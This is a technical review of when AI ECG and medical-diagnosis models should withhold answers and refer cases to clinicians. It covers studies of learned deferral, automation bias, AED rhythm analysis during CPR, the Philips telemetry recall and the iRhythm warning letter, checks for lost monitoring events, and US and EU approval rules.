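| Yearly stroke risk | Cost of a missed case | Cheapest cut-off | Original signals | Added noise | Original, both at 0.5 | Added noise, both at 0.5 |
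|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $1,123 | 0.381 | −3.5% | +0.5% | −1.5% | +0.5% |
| 3.7% | $1,662 | 0.293 | −8.1% | −3.8% | −3.0% | −1.7% |
| 5.5% | $2,471 | 0.218 | −13.2% | −12.9% | −5.5% | −5.0% |

The cost rule helped most when a missed case cost much more than a false alarm. However, more than half of the saving on the original signals came from lowering the cut-off for reporting AF, which a developer could do without withholding any answers. The totals also include a fixed $376 per person for the device and a nurse's assessment, which neither rule can reduce, so the percentages understate the effect on avoidable costs.

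The moderate noise in the table raised the number of false alarms at the 0.5 cut-off from 409 to 3,746. With weaker noise and both rules at 0.5, the cost rule was slightly worse in two of the three settings. With the strongest noise, the network classified 93% of segments as AF at that cut-off, and the two rules had almost the same cost. A hospital therefore can't assume that a cost ranking will keep its advantage when the signal gets worse.

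Bench assumed that a wearer can repeat a withheld reading with negligible burden, and left withheld readings out of the totals. If withholding carried no penalty, Chow's rule would make it best to withhold everything, so the totals can show which predictions to withhold first, but not how many. At the highest stroke risk, withholding half of the original segments left 2,039 of the 5,797 with AF without a result. Some would probably give a clear result on a second try, but in the Amsterdam smartwatch study, the first repeat resolved only 17 of 32 unclassified recordings.

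Bench calls the cost model a toy and also acknowledges that it assigns a year's stroke risk to every missed 25-second segment, although a wearable may well detect the same patient's AF a few minutes later. A realistic model would assign the risk to each missed patient, but the recordings were too short for that.

### Training a model to decide when to defer

Developers can also train a model to either answer or refer the case to a clinician, an approach called learned deferral. Training penalises both errors and referrals. If the data include clinicians' own readings, the model can learn which cases clinicians read more accurately than it does. This approach accounts for clinicians' mistakes, but the patterns the model learns may not hold at another hospital or with other staff.

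In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned deferral rules with five uncertainty scores on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They measured the average of sensitivity and specificity on the images the model kept.

Both learned rules at first improved performance on the remaining images, but performance began to fall at about 15% deferral for one rule and 40% for the other. One rule mainly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the model would have misread them. Small changes in the penalty for a referral also caused large changes in the share of images deferred, so a hospital would struggle to predict the workload.

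The researchers then added blur or random noise to the test images. This made the learned rules even harder to control, and with noise, one of them deferred correctly classified images more readily than misclassified ones. SWAG, which fits a distribution to the weights a network passes through during training and samples several sets of weights from it, gave the best uncertainty score. With added noise, only SWAG and a network trained with variational inference still worked as intended. Monte Carlo dropout did badly even on the original images, where accuracy fell as it deferred more of them. The team applied dropout at only one point near the end of the network, which may have weakened it.

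These results favour some uncertainty scores under blur and noise, but they do not resolve the harder problem of a new device. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, the models' AUCs for glaucoma ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, close to guessing. Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these photographs because models this inaccurate would have few answers worth keeping.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays using readings from real radiologists, whereas earlier studies had usually simulated the readers. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached 92.0% accuracy, the same as the AI alone. Adding the option of a radiologist who could see the AI's result raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to a radiologist.

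However, a version of the rule that received only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart, did equally well. For a given finding, that version has to send every image to the same kind of reader, even if the image is blurred or unfamiliar. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader because different groups had read different images, so the study did not test whether a rule can adapt to an individual clinician.

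### Reading the rhythm during chest compressions

A public automated external defibrillator (AED) lets bystanders treat someone whose heart has stopped pumping. It analyses the ECG and gives a shock if a shock can correct the rhythm, which is mainly the case for ventricular fibrillation, where the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. Chest compressions distort the ECG, so the rescuer normally has to stop while the device analyses it, and longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival.

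Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, tested software that analyses the ECG while chest compressions continue. Removing the compression noise first is difficult because its frequencies overlap with those of ventricular fibrillation. In the group's earlier work, a noise-removal network turned the nearly flat trace of asystole into what looked like organised waves. The new software therefore classifies the noisy ECG directly.

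The software analyses eight seconds of signal in two stages. A network trained on equal numbers of shockable and non-shockable rhythms first labels the segment as one or the other. The software then checks that label with one of two other networks, choosing the one whose training data was 80% rhythms of that type. This second network is biased towards the first label, so if its result differs, the evidence is weak and the software classes the segment as indeterminate.

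Lim and colleagues trained the networks on public ECG databases and tested them on recordings from 464 other people. The test recordings came from the AED manufacturer Defibtech, where two of the four researchers work. The researchers added compression noise that AEDs had recorded during real resuscitations of patients in asystole. They used two noise levels, 0 dB and −3 dB, the second with twice the noise power of the first. Each level had six versions, five of them with extra noise from the noise stress test. The table gives the range of results across these versions and the performance that the American Heart Association (AHA) requires of AEDs.

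| Rhythm | People (AHA minimum for a test) | AHA requirement | Result at 0 dB | Result at −3 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 169 (100) | Specificity above 99% | 99.2–99.4% | 98.4–98.7% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | 214 (30) | Specificity above 95% | 95.5–96.2% | 93.9–94.5% |
| Asystole | 9 (100) | Specificity above 95% | 86.7–91.5% | 85.0–90.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 41 (200) | Sensitivity above 90% | 95.8–98.3% | 92.1% or more |
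| Ventricular tachycardia | 31 (50) | Sensitivity above 75% | 90.3–93.1% | 89.8% or more |

Only the first two groups were large enough for a formal test. The software met both requirements in all six versions at 0 dB and in none at −3 dB. The AHA wrote its requirements for ECGs without compression noise, so this is a harder test than current devices face. But the researchers added the noise to clean recordings, which may not reproduce the ECG of a beating or fibrillating heart during real compressions.

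The software left 1.1% to 1.5% of segments indeterminate at 0 dB. Lim and colleagues scored these as "no shock", so an indeterminate result counted as an error if the patient needed a shock. With compression noise alone, sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation was 98.2% under this scoring and would have been 99.1% without the indeterminate segments. By contrast, the commercial algorithm cprINSIGHT reaches no decision in about 30% of clinical analyses, and its published performance covers only the analyses in which it does reach one.

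This scoring is stricter for sensitivity than for specificity. An indeterminate result counts as correct for anyone who does not need a shock, whereas the stricter smartwatch analyses count unclassified tracings as failures in both groups. The convention is reasonable if the device only withholds the shock, but it is too lenient if an indeterminate result interrupts compressions, because patients who do not need a shock would also lose compression time. Specificity for sinus rhythm exceeded the requirement by less than half a percentage point, so it could fall below the requirement if indeterminate results counted as errors.

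The researchers compared withholding by disagreement with four other rules that withheld the same number of segments. Disagreement left the fewest errors among the answered segments in all twelve conditions, but its average advantage over withholding the segments with probabilities closest to the cut-off was only 0.25 percentage points. A single network of similar size that never withheld an answer also met the requirements in five of the six versions at 0 dB. It took about six times as long per decision, but its accuracy did not differ significantly.

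When an ECG is doubtful, an AED can prompt rescuers to pause compressions so that it can record a cleaner one. In Chow's terms, the pause replaces referral to a cardiologist, which an AED cannot make, and the penalty is the interruption to compressions. The commercial algorithm AWC already requests a pause in 27.7% of analyses. It does so whenever it detects a shockable rhythm during compressions, then confirms the finding before advising a shock.

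Lim and colleagues suggest pausing only after an indeterminate result, which would affect 1.1% to 1.5% of segments at 0 dB. They have not tested this design. It would pause much less often than AWC, which checks every proposed shock on a cleaner ECG, but it would shock on the noisy ECG whenever both networks agree on a shock, even if both are wrong.

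## After the model defers: a study of 259 clinicians and the Philips telemetry recall

A deferral helps a patient only if the case reaches a clinician and the clinician decides well. Simulations such as the Utrecht group's assume both. But in an experiment with 259 clinicians, participants left more patients untreated when told that a model had deferred than when no model was involved. And for two years, a heart-monitoring service owned by Philips failed to send technicians some arrhythmias that they should have reviewed, including episodes that an algorithm had already identified.

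### Treating patients after a deferral

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked hospital clinicians in nine US states to decide on treatment for patients described in an online survey. The patients had acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these conditions, and each has its own standard drug treatment. The clinicians saw each patient's history, laboratory results and chest X-ray, but did not read an ECG.

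Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For each of the six, a model scored the likelihood of each of three conditions. A random 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not evidence for or against the condition.

The researchers chose which scores to withhold by comparing them with diagnoses physicians had already established. They also withheld a few correct predictions, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect uncertainty score. The study therefore tests how clinicians respond to a deferral, not whether a model can pick the right cases to defer. The table shows the clinicians' decisions about the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong.

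| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed (false negatives) | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrong diagnoses made (false positives) | 28% | 44% | 21% |

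Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and deferral recovered 5 of them. The remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant, but false negatives rose significantly, from 31% to 42%, so clinicians undertreated patients more often after a deferral.

If a patient had one of these conditions, the withheld prediction was nearly always a wrong "unlikely". Clinicians who saw that prediction missed 41% of the needed treatments, and those who saw the deferral missed 42%. Hiding the wrong answer therefore did not help patients who needed treatment. The whole benefit of deferral came from fewer unneeded treatments. This comparison is between randomly assigned groups, so it is more reliable than the comparison with no AI. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the latter comparison.

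The results for diagnosis are more favourable to deferral. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, returned almost to its level without AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The evidence that deferral leads to undertreatment is therefore weaker than the treatment figures alone suggest, although both sets of figures changed in the same direction.

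Deferrals seemed to affect clinicians less if they had used a decision-support tool in practice. Among the 181 who had never used one, the false-negative rate for treatment rose from 30% without AI to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had, it rose from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians. Training might help clinicians interpret a deferral, but the study does not show that it would.

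Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. Or the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention. For 23 patients, the model deferred on 28 predictions and still showed the other 41, so a clinician typically saw one or two scores beside the message. An ECG model that gives each diagnosis its own probability could create the same situation if it reported AF, for example, but deferred on a possible heart attack. Withholding all predictions for an ECG, as Barandas and colleagues did, would avoid this. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none. In that experiment, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

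The estimated benefit of deferral shrinks if the deferral message makes the reader less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 ECGs, the model and a physician who read 90% of the 200 referred ECGs correctly made 60 errors in total. If deferral lowered the physician's accuracy by 7 percentage points, the total would rise to 74. The drop could be smaller for ECGs, or absent, but researchers would have to show real deferrals to real readers to find out, because a simulation cannot measure it.

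### How wrong computer statements affect ECG readers

Clinicians have used computer interpretations of ECGs for decades, and several studies have examined what happens when the computer is wrong. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, reviewed ECGs that software had labelled as AF or atrial flutter, from 988 patients at primary care centres in southern Sweden. Expert readers found 89 of these reports wrong, most often because extra beats had made the rhythm irregular. Major artifacts were present in only nine.

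For 77 of the 89, the researchers found the primary care physician's interpretation. The physician had corrected the computer's error in 41 cases and accepted it in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding, without needing them. None had a major bleed. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

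If the software had deferred on these ECGs, it would not have made the wrong suggestion, but a primary care physician would still have had to read a difficult trace. The nine consultations are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that deferred ECGs should go to a cardiologist rather than back to whoever ordered them.

Experiments can separate the computer's influence from the difficulty of the ECG. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018) analysed 9,000 readings by doctors in specialist training. When they saw an incorrect automated diagnosis, accuracy dropped by 43% among cardiology trainees and 59% among trainees in other fields. The doctors' confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right, so a hospital can't rely on them to ask for help when the software has misled them. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found that a single correct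 suggestion raised accuracy and a single wrong one substantially reduced it.

A wrong statement can also change treatment without changing how a doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 doctors in training read the same ECG, some of them with a false computer report of acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those with the false report recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those without it. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect may differ for others. Still, it shows that an evaluation of deferral should record both how clinicians read the ECG and how they treat the patient.

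In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, a study of 159,630 ECGs, physicians changed about 30% of the automated reports. Those with less than 15 years of experience changed 25%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%. These rates do not measure how often the changes were correct.

Leaving an ECG uninterpreted can have the same effect as a false negative. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, half of which showed a heart attack that requires an urgent procedure. The software detected 58 of the 100 heart attacks and raised no false alarms. For the 42 it missed, one of its most common outputs was "data quality prohibits interpretation". If a hospital prepares for the procedure only after a positive computer result, it will not prepare for a patient whose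 ECG gets that output, just as if the software had reported a normal ECG.

### When hiding an answer lowers accuracy

Withholding uncertain diagnoses has a drawback as well as a benefit, because some of them would have been right and helped the reader. Lindow and colleagues summarise a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that measured how computer interpretations affected the accuracy of doctors training in internal medicine. Correct interpretations raised the doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68%, while incorrect ones lowered it from 57% to 48%.

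If $r$ is the probability that the computer is right, showing its diagnosis changes the reader's accuracy by

$$15r - 9(1-r)$$

percentage points. This is positive when $r$ exceeds 9/24, or 37.5%. By this measure, software should hide a diagnosis only if it is more likely than not to be wrong, and by a clear margin. The uncertainty limits tested so far do not select such ECGs reliably. When the deep ensemble of Barandas and colleagues withheld answers, 45% of the withheld answers were right on the Chinese data, 41% in Georgia and 32% in Germany. With readers like those in the trial, hiding these answers would have lowered accuracy on the withheld ECGs by about 2 points in China and 1 point in Georgia, and raised it by about 1 point in Germany.

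The study of respiratory failure gives a very different threshold. Treatment accuracy rose by only 5 points, from 76% to 81%, for conditions where the model was mostly right, and fell by 12 points where it was mostly wrong. By these figures, showing a prediction would help on balance only if it had at least a 71% chance of being right, and hiding the predictions would have been better on all three of Barandas and colleagues' datasets.

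Both calculations are rough because they treat every error as equally harmful and assume that a deferral has the same effect as having no computer at all. The experiment with 259 clinicians casts doubt on the second assumption. Still, the gap between 37.5% and 71% shows that a developer cannot set a deferral limit from the model's accuracy alone. The limit also depends on how much the intended readers gain from correct advice and how easily wrong advice misleads them. A hospital might do better to show an uncertain diagnosis with a warning than to hide it, and could test the two designs against each other.

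### Technicians compared with DeepRhythmAI

In long-term monitoring, a technician usually receives the software's findings, checks the recording and decides what a physician should see. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with an AI model called DeepRhythmAI, using recordings from 14,606 US patients that lasted two weeks on average. During routine care, 167 certified technicians had reviewed the recordings with older software. DeepRhythmAI then analysed the same recordings on its own, and panels of cardiologists judged a sample of the rhythms that the technicians or the model had reported.

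The study focused on critical arrhythmias, such as long pauses and sustained ventricular tachycardia. The technicians missed a critical arrhythmia in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 3.2 for DeepRhythmAI. A miss meant overlooking every episode of that arrhythmia in the recording. The difference between the AI and the technicians was largest in recordings of eight days or more. In the table, "correct reports" means the share of reported episodes that the cardiologists confirmed.

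| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, AI | Sensitivity, technicians | Correct reports, AI | Correct reports, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF, 30 seconds or more | 99% | 91% | 82% | 89% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, 30 seconds or more | 97% | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 98% | 64% | 27% | 68% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 81% | 66% | 91% |
| Complete block between atria and ventricles | 96% | 53% | 51% | 76% |

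These results are evidence against treating human review as a guarantee. The technicians checked the events their software detected and also reviewed the rest of the recording, yet they missed complete heart block in almost half of the patients who had it.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that DeepRhythmAI could safely replace the technicians and report directly to physicians. False alarms would rise from one in 14 recordings to about one in six. Nearly three quarters of the AI's reports of ventricular tachycardia were wrong. Physicians did not act on the reports in this study, so it cannot show whether they would examine each one carefully or begin to dismiss them. The experiments on wrong computer statements suggest that some false alarms would also lead to unnecessary treatment.

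The comparison has other limits. The study could not count arrhythmias that both the technicians and the AI had missed, so the true miss rates may be higher. The technicians might have done better with different software. All the recordings came from one type of two-lead device, made by Medicalgorithmics. The company also makes DeepRhythmAI and took part in the research, though the steering group met without its employees. The study did not test deferral. With direct reporting, nobody would see the parts of a recording in which the AI found nothing.

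### The Philips recall

Philips's Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry service uses a wearable monitor to send ECG data from the patient's home to a central application. Technicians can review only the events they receive there, and they notify the clinician who ordered the monitoring if an event meets certain criteria. The service is not for patients whose arrhythmias may be life-threatening and require monitoring in hospital.

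According to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, a notice from the US medical device regulator, the application did not send technicians some of the events it received between July 2022 and July 2024. These included episodes that an algorithm had identified as AF, pauses, supraventricular or ventricular tachycardia, and blocks between the atria and ventricles. Some met the criteria for notifying the clinician, but nobody notified the clinician. FDA knows of reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem, but these reports do not establish that earlier review would have prevented them.

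According to FDA's recall record, *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), the technical cause was that a step called Secondary Analysis had been switched off in the application, which Philips' subsidiary Braemar makes. FDA lists the underlying cause as "Use error", while Philips (2025) called it "a software configuration issue". Both descriptions would fit if someone had chosen the wrong setting, but FDA does not explain in its documents who switched the step off or why. Only one copy of the software was in use, so a single setting could affect patients across the United States. The record lists 41,282 customers.

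This was a routing failure, not a failure of uncertainty estimation. Nothing in FDA's account suggests that the algorithm was overconfident or that noise had impaired its performance. The application did not pass on episodes that the algorithm had correctly identified, so even a perfect uncertainty score would have made no difference for them. The same kind of application could also fail to pass on the most doubtful ECGs that a model defers.

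The correction also depended on clinicians taking action. On 18 December 2024, Philips wrote to the affected practices and offered to reprocess their patients' data. By then, an event from July 2022 was 29 months old. A clinician had to log in to a website, review a list of patients and choose whose data Philips should reprocess, with "None" among the options. Philips would add any newly found urgent events to a summary report instead of sending them through its normal channels for urgent notifications, and it would not contact patients. If a practice ignored the letter, its patients' missing events could remain unread.

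### Missing transmissions from the Zio AT patch

Other monitoring services have lost events at different points. FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter to the maker of the Zio AT patch, reports that the patch could transmit at most 100 patient-triggered events and 500 automatically detected ones. After that, it stopped sending the patient's data for review. The instructions did not disclose this built-in limit to physicians, and patients received no notice when the patch reached it.

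iRhythm had expected patches to reach the limit only rarely, but they reached it more often. The company had received complaints since at least 2019, and FDA inspectors found that these included two deaths and significant arrhythmias that physicians had not heard about. In one complaint quoted in the FDA's inspection record, a patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, and the report came a week later. iRhythm maintained that the limit was a design feature, not a fault.

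Such a limit is particularly risky for the patients who most need monitoring, because frequent arrhythmias use up the allowance sooner. False detections would also use it up, so a noisy recording could stop the transmission of later, real events. A developer who caps deferrals to protect clinicians from overwork would create the same risk, unless the software warns someone before it reaches the cap.

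The letter also says that when a patient's registration was incomplete, iRhythm received the ECG collected by the patch, but its staff could not read it. The company had known about this since 2017. FDA confirmed 39 examples, including AF and slow heart rhythms that required a call to the physician.

### Checks that would reveal a lost event

The most direct check is to compare the number of events that enter a service with the number that people review. Every event the service receives should end up in one of a few categories:

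$$N_{\text{missing}} = N_{\text{received}} - N_{\text{reviewed}} - N_{\text{dismissed by rule}} - N_{\text{waiting}}$$

Suppose a service receives 10,000 events in a day. Technicians review 9,600, the software dismisses 300 as duplicates, and 60 are still waiting. The other 40 are missing, and someone should find them that day. Comparing these counts at Philips could have exposed the problem in July 2022 instead of two years later.

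The result depends on where the counting starts. If Philips had counted events only after the disabled step, the totals would have matched even though events were missing. The count has to come from a separate record made as the data arrive. Software should also record a reason for each event it dismisses, or events lost through a faulty rule could go unnoticed in the "dismissed" category.

The service could not have discovered the Zio AT limit by counting the events it received, because the later ones never reached it. The device has to keep its own count of detected events and report it regularly, even when it sends no ECG. The service could then see, for example, that a patch had detected 620 events but transmitted only 500. An alarm for any event that had waited too long would have caught the unreadable recordings, provided it covered patients with incomplete registration.

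The service could test the live system every day without relying on anyone's count. Staff would send a stored recording of ventricular tachycardia through it under a fictitious patient's name, then confirm that a technician opened the recording and that a notification went out. The Philips fault affected only some events, so a single test recording might have passed through normally. The tests would therefore need to cover each type of arrhythmia and each route through the software, and staff should repeat them after every update or change of settings. The FDA's recall record covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the fault apparently survived several updates.

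A service can also watch for a sudden fall in the number of events that reach its technicians. If they normally receive about 1,000 a day and 5% go missing, the loss of 50 is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation, which would be about 32 if events were independent. But over 30 days, 1,500 events would be missing, against a typical variation of about 173. Real events cluster because one patient may have hundreds, so the variation would be larger and detection slower, but two years is ample time to notice a lasting drop of that size.

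None of these counts shows whether the technicians interpreted the events correctly. To check that, a second reader has to review a random sample of complete recordings, including those with no reported arrhythmia. If technicians miss a critical arrhythmia in 4.4% of patients, as in the DeepRhythmAI study, a sample of 100 recordings has about a 99% chance of containing at least one such miss. At the AI's rate of 0.32%, the chance is only about 27%, so a service that relies on a more accurate model needs a much larger sample to find its misses.

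## Approval rules and the safety case for deferral

Regulators review a whole product for a stated use, not an uncertainty score on its own, and the maker has to show how accurate the product is. US and EU rules for ECG software all cover accuracy, and some cover signal quality. None explicitly requires an uncertainty score for each recording, or proof that a deferred ECG reaches someone who reads it correctly. A maker who relies on deferral therefore has to argue that deferred ECGs will be read correctly, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

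### US conditions for ECG software

FDA places much ECG software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. Products in this class often have to meet special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. FDA sets these controls when it grants a De Novo request for the first product of a new type. Makers of later products then have to show that theirs are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

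FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) established 21 CFR 870.2345, the regulation that covers consumer ECG software such as Apple's. The maker must show that, under the expected conditions of use, the software obtains ECGs good enough to display and analyse. It must also report sensitivity and either specificity or the share of positive results that are correct. Users must be able to interpret the result and understand when to seek medical care, and the label must describe situations in which the software may do worse. The regulation sets no limit on inconclusive results and does not specify whether they count as failures.

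Regulation 21 CFR 870.2380 covers software that suggests a single heart condition, other than an arrhythmia, for follow-up, so it does not cover AF detectors. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* created the category for a product that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. FDA had used the number 870.2380 since 2023, but eCFR's *Cardiovascular Monitoring Devices*, the contents list in the government's online regulations, still omitted it in July 2026.

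These special controls are more demanding. The test data must cover the range of data quality the software is likely to receive and come from at least three sites not used in training. The maker must report results for each site and each type of recording equipment, describe how the software controls the quality of incoming signals, and name the compatible recorders on the label.

Reporting results separately for each recorder addresses dataset shift for groups of recordings. It can show that the software does worse on one recorder, but the software is not required to recognise an unfamiliar ECG when it receives one. FDA lists using the software with an unsupported population or recorder as a risk, and relies on labelling, usability testing and software checks to control it. For example, the Viz HCM label excludes patients with pacemakers, but this works only if someone keeps their ECGs out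 of the software.

The study that the FDA accepted for Viz HCM also left out ECGs with a corrupt lead. Its sensitivity of 68.4% and specificity of 99.1% therefore do not measure how well the software works when an electrode comes off.

### Unreadable recordings in Apple's study

FDA's summary for Apple's ECG app, hosted by the consultancy Innolitics, gives unusually full figures on recordings the app did not diagnose. Apple enrolled 602 people, about half of them in AF. Staff coached them on posture and grip and let them rest for five minutes before each person made a 30-second recording with a prototype watch and a 12-lead ECG at the same time. The study had no app result for 46 people, mostly because of technical faults. Of the other 556 recordings, the app gave a diagnosis for 488, marked 49 as unreadable and left 19 unclassified. The table covers the people whose 12-lead ECG showed AF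 or sinus rhythm.

| 12-lead ECG | App reported AF | App reported sinus rhythm | Unclassified | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF (277) | 236 | 4 | 7 | 30 |
| Sinus rhythm (263) | 1 | 238 | 6 | 18 |

Among recordings with a diagnosis, sensitivity was 98.3% and specificity was 99.6%. Apple's goals were 90% and 92%, which the study plan applied only to these recordings. If unanswered recordings count as failures, the figures drop to 85.2% and 90.5%, and the app would have missed both goals. FDA knew this when it granted the request, and noted that about one reading in eight was inconclusive.

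Cardiologists judged 35 of the 531 app recordings they reviewed (7%) to be unreadable, not far below the app's own rate of 9%. In Basel, by contrast, cardiologists could interpret nearly all the tracings that smartwatches left unclassified. The volunteers were also coached and rested, which made this a favourable test of "anticipated conditions of use". The app gave no diagnosis for 12% of recordings in this study, compared with about a fifth in later hospital studies. FDA (2025) cleared a similar feature for the WHOOP wristband, and Innolitics reports an inconclusive rate of 11% for it.

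### A clearance that sets rejected ECGs aside

FDA (2023) cleared software from the company Anumana that screens for a low ejection fraction (the heart's main pumping chamber ejects 40% or less of its blood with each beat). The test used records from 16,000 patients in four US health systems. The software's quality checks excluded 2,040 of them (13%), and the summary gives accuracy only for the other 13,960. Of these, 1,096 had a low ejection fraction, and the software detected 84.5%, or about 926.

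Every patient in the study had undergone an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures ejection fraction. The company could therefore count how many of the excluded ECGs came from patients with the condition. If they were as common there as among the other patients, there were about 160, and the software detected

$$\frac{926}{1096+160} \approx 74\%$$

of all patients with a low ejection fraction. The study's target was 80%. Just 62 such patients among the 2,040 would bring the result below it. A repeat ECG might well pass the quality check, so 74% describes a clinic where nobody repeats the recording. Still, a hospital needs both numbers to decide how much effort to put into repeats.

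Innolitics describes another cleared product for low ejection fraction that was tested in the same way. Its maker excluded 307 recordings for poor signal quality and validated the software on 3,456 people.

### FDA's guidance on AI devices

FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, covering both the application and the product's later life, and has not yet finalized it. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that it had moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Guidance sets out FDA's recommendations and, unlike special controls, does not bind makers.

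*FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the draft's main sections, which include risk assessment, data management, validation and performance monitoring. None is devoted to uncertainty or withheld answers. The draft also uses "validation" only in its device-regulation sense, so makers should not use the word for choosing and tuning a model. This matters for deferral because several of the research groups with the best-looking results chose their uncertainty limits on the test data.

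A maker may want to change the limit after approval, or retrain the model on ECGs that it deferred. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers such changes. In the original application, the maker describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and it can then make them without a new application. For a deferral system, the plan should include a test of the referral workload, since a small change in the limit can greatly increase the number of ECGs clinicians have to read.

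### EU rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Under it, software that informs diagnosis usually needs review by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Diagnostic devices must be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and the maker must state the limits of that accuracy. Software must perform reliably and repeatably, and the maker must reduce the risks from a fault as far as possible. The regulation does not mention uncertainty scores or inputs unlike the training data, so the maker has to decide whether they matter for a particular product.

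The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's review. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The Act's preamble gives a non-binding example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when a system meets anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. This is similar to withholding an answer for an unfamiliar input.

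Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limitations, noticing when it malfunctions, and overriding or ignoring its output. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A manufacturer could comply by showing the ECG trace beside each diagnosis and training staff, without measuring whether staff catch the system's errors.

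The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states backed a new date of 2 August 2028.

### Standards that test noise

Makers usually show compliance by following technical standards. For ECG algorithms, the main ones are ANSI/AAMI EC57, a US standard for testing and reporting, and IEC 60601-2-47, an international standard for portable recorders. WHOOP used both. Both include the noise stress test among their reference databases, which gives makers an agreed way to measure how added noise affects heartbeat detection.

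These standards specify how to calculate and report results more than how good the results must be. EC57 also sets a useful precedent for diagnostic software that withholds answers. It provides for "shutdown", when an algorithm stops labelling beats because the signal is poor, and for reporting the beats missed during that time.

Much of IEC 60601-2-47 concerns hardware. For example, Apple followed it to test the electrical noise its watch produces and how well the watch rejects interference common to both electrodes. A device can pass these tests and still give a confident but wrong diagnosis when the wearer moves.

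| Rule or standard | Signal quality | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US, consumer ECG software | Maker shows that ECGs are good enough to analyse | Label describes situations with worse performance |
| US, notification software | Maker describes quality controls and tests on realistic data | New test sites, results by recorder, limits on the label |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Left to the maker | Left to the maker |
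| EU AI Act | General resilience to errors and faults | Safe interruption suggested in the preamble |
| EC57 and IEC 60601-2-47 | Tests with added noise | Not covered |

### Risk management and the clinical safety case

When the rules leave a decision to the maker, the maker usually follows ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The maker lists hazards, estimates the risk from each, reduces the risks that are too high and checks that the measures work. The maker must also define and justify an acceptable level of risk, because the standard does not set one.

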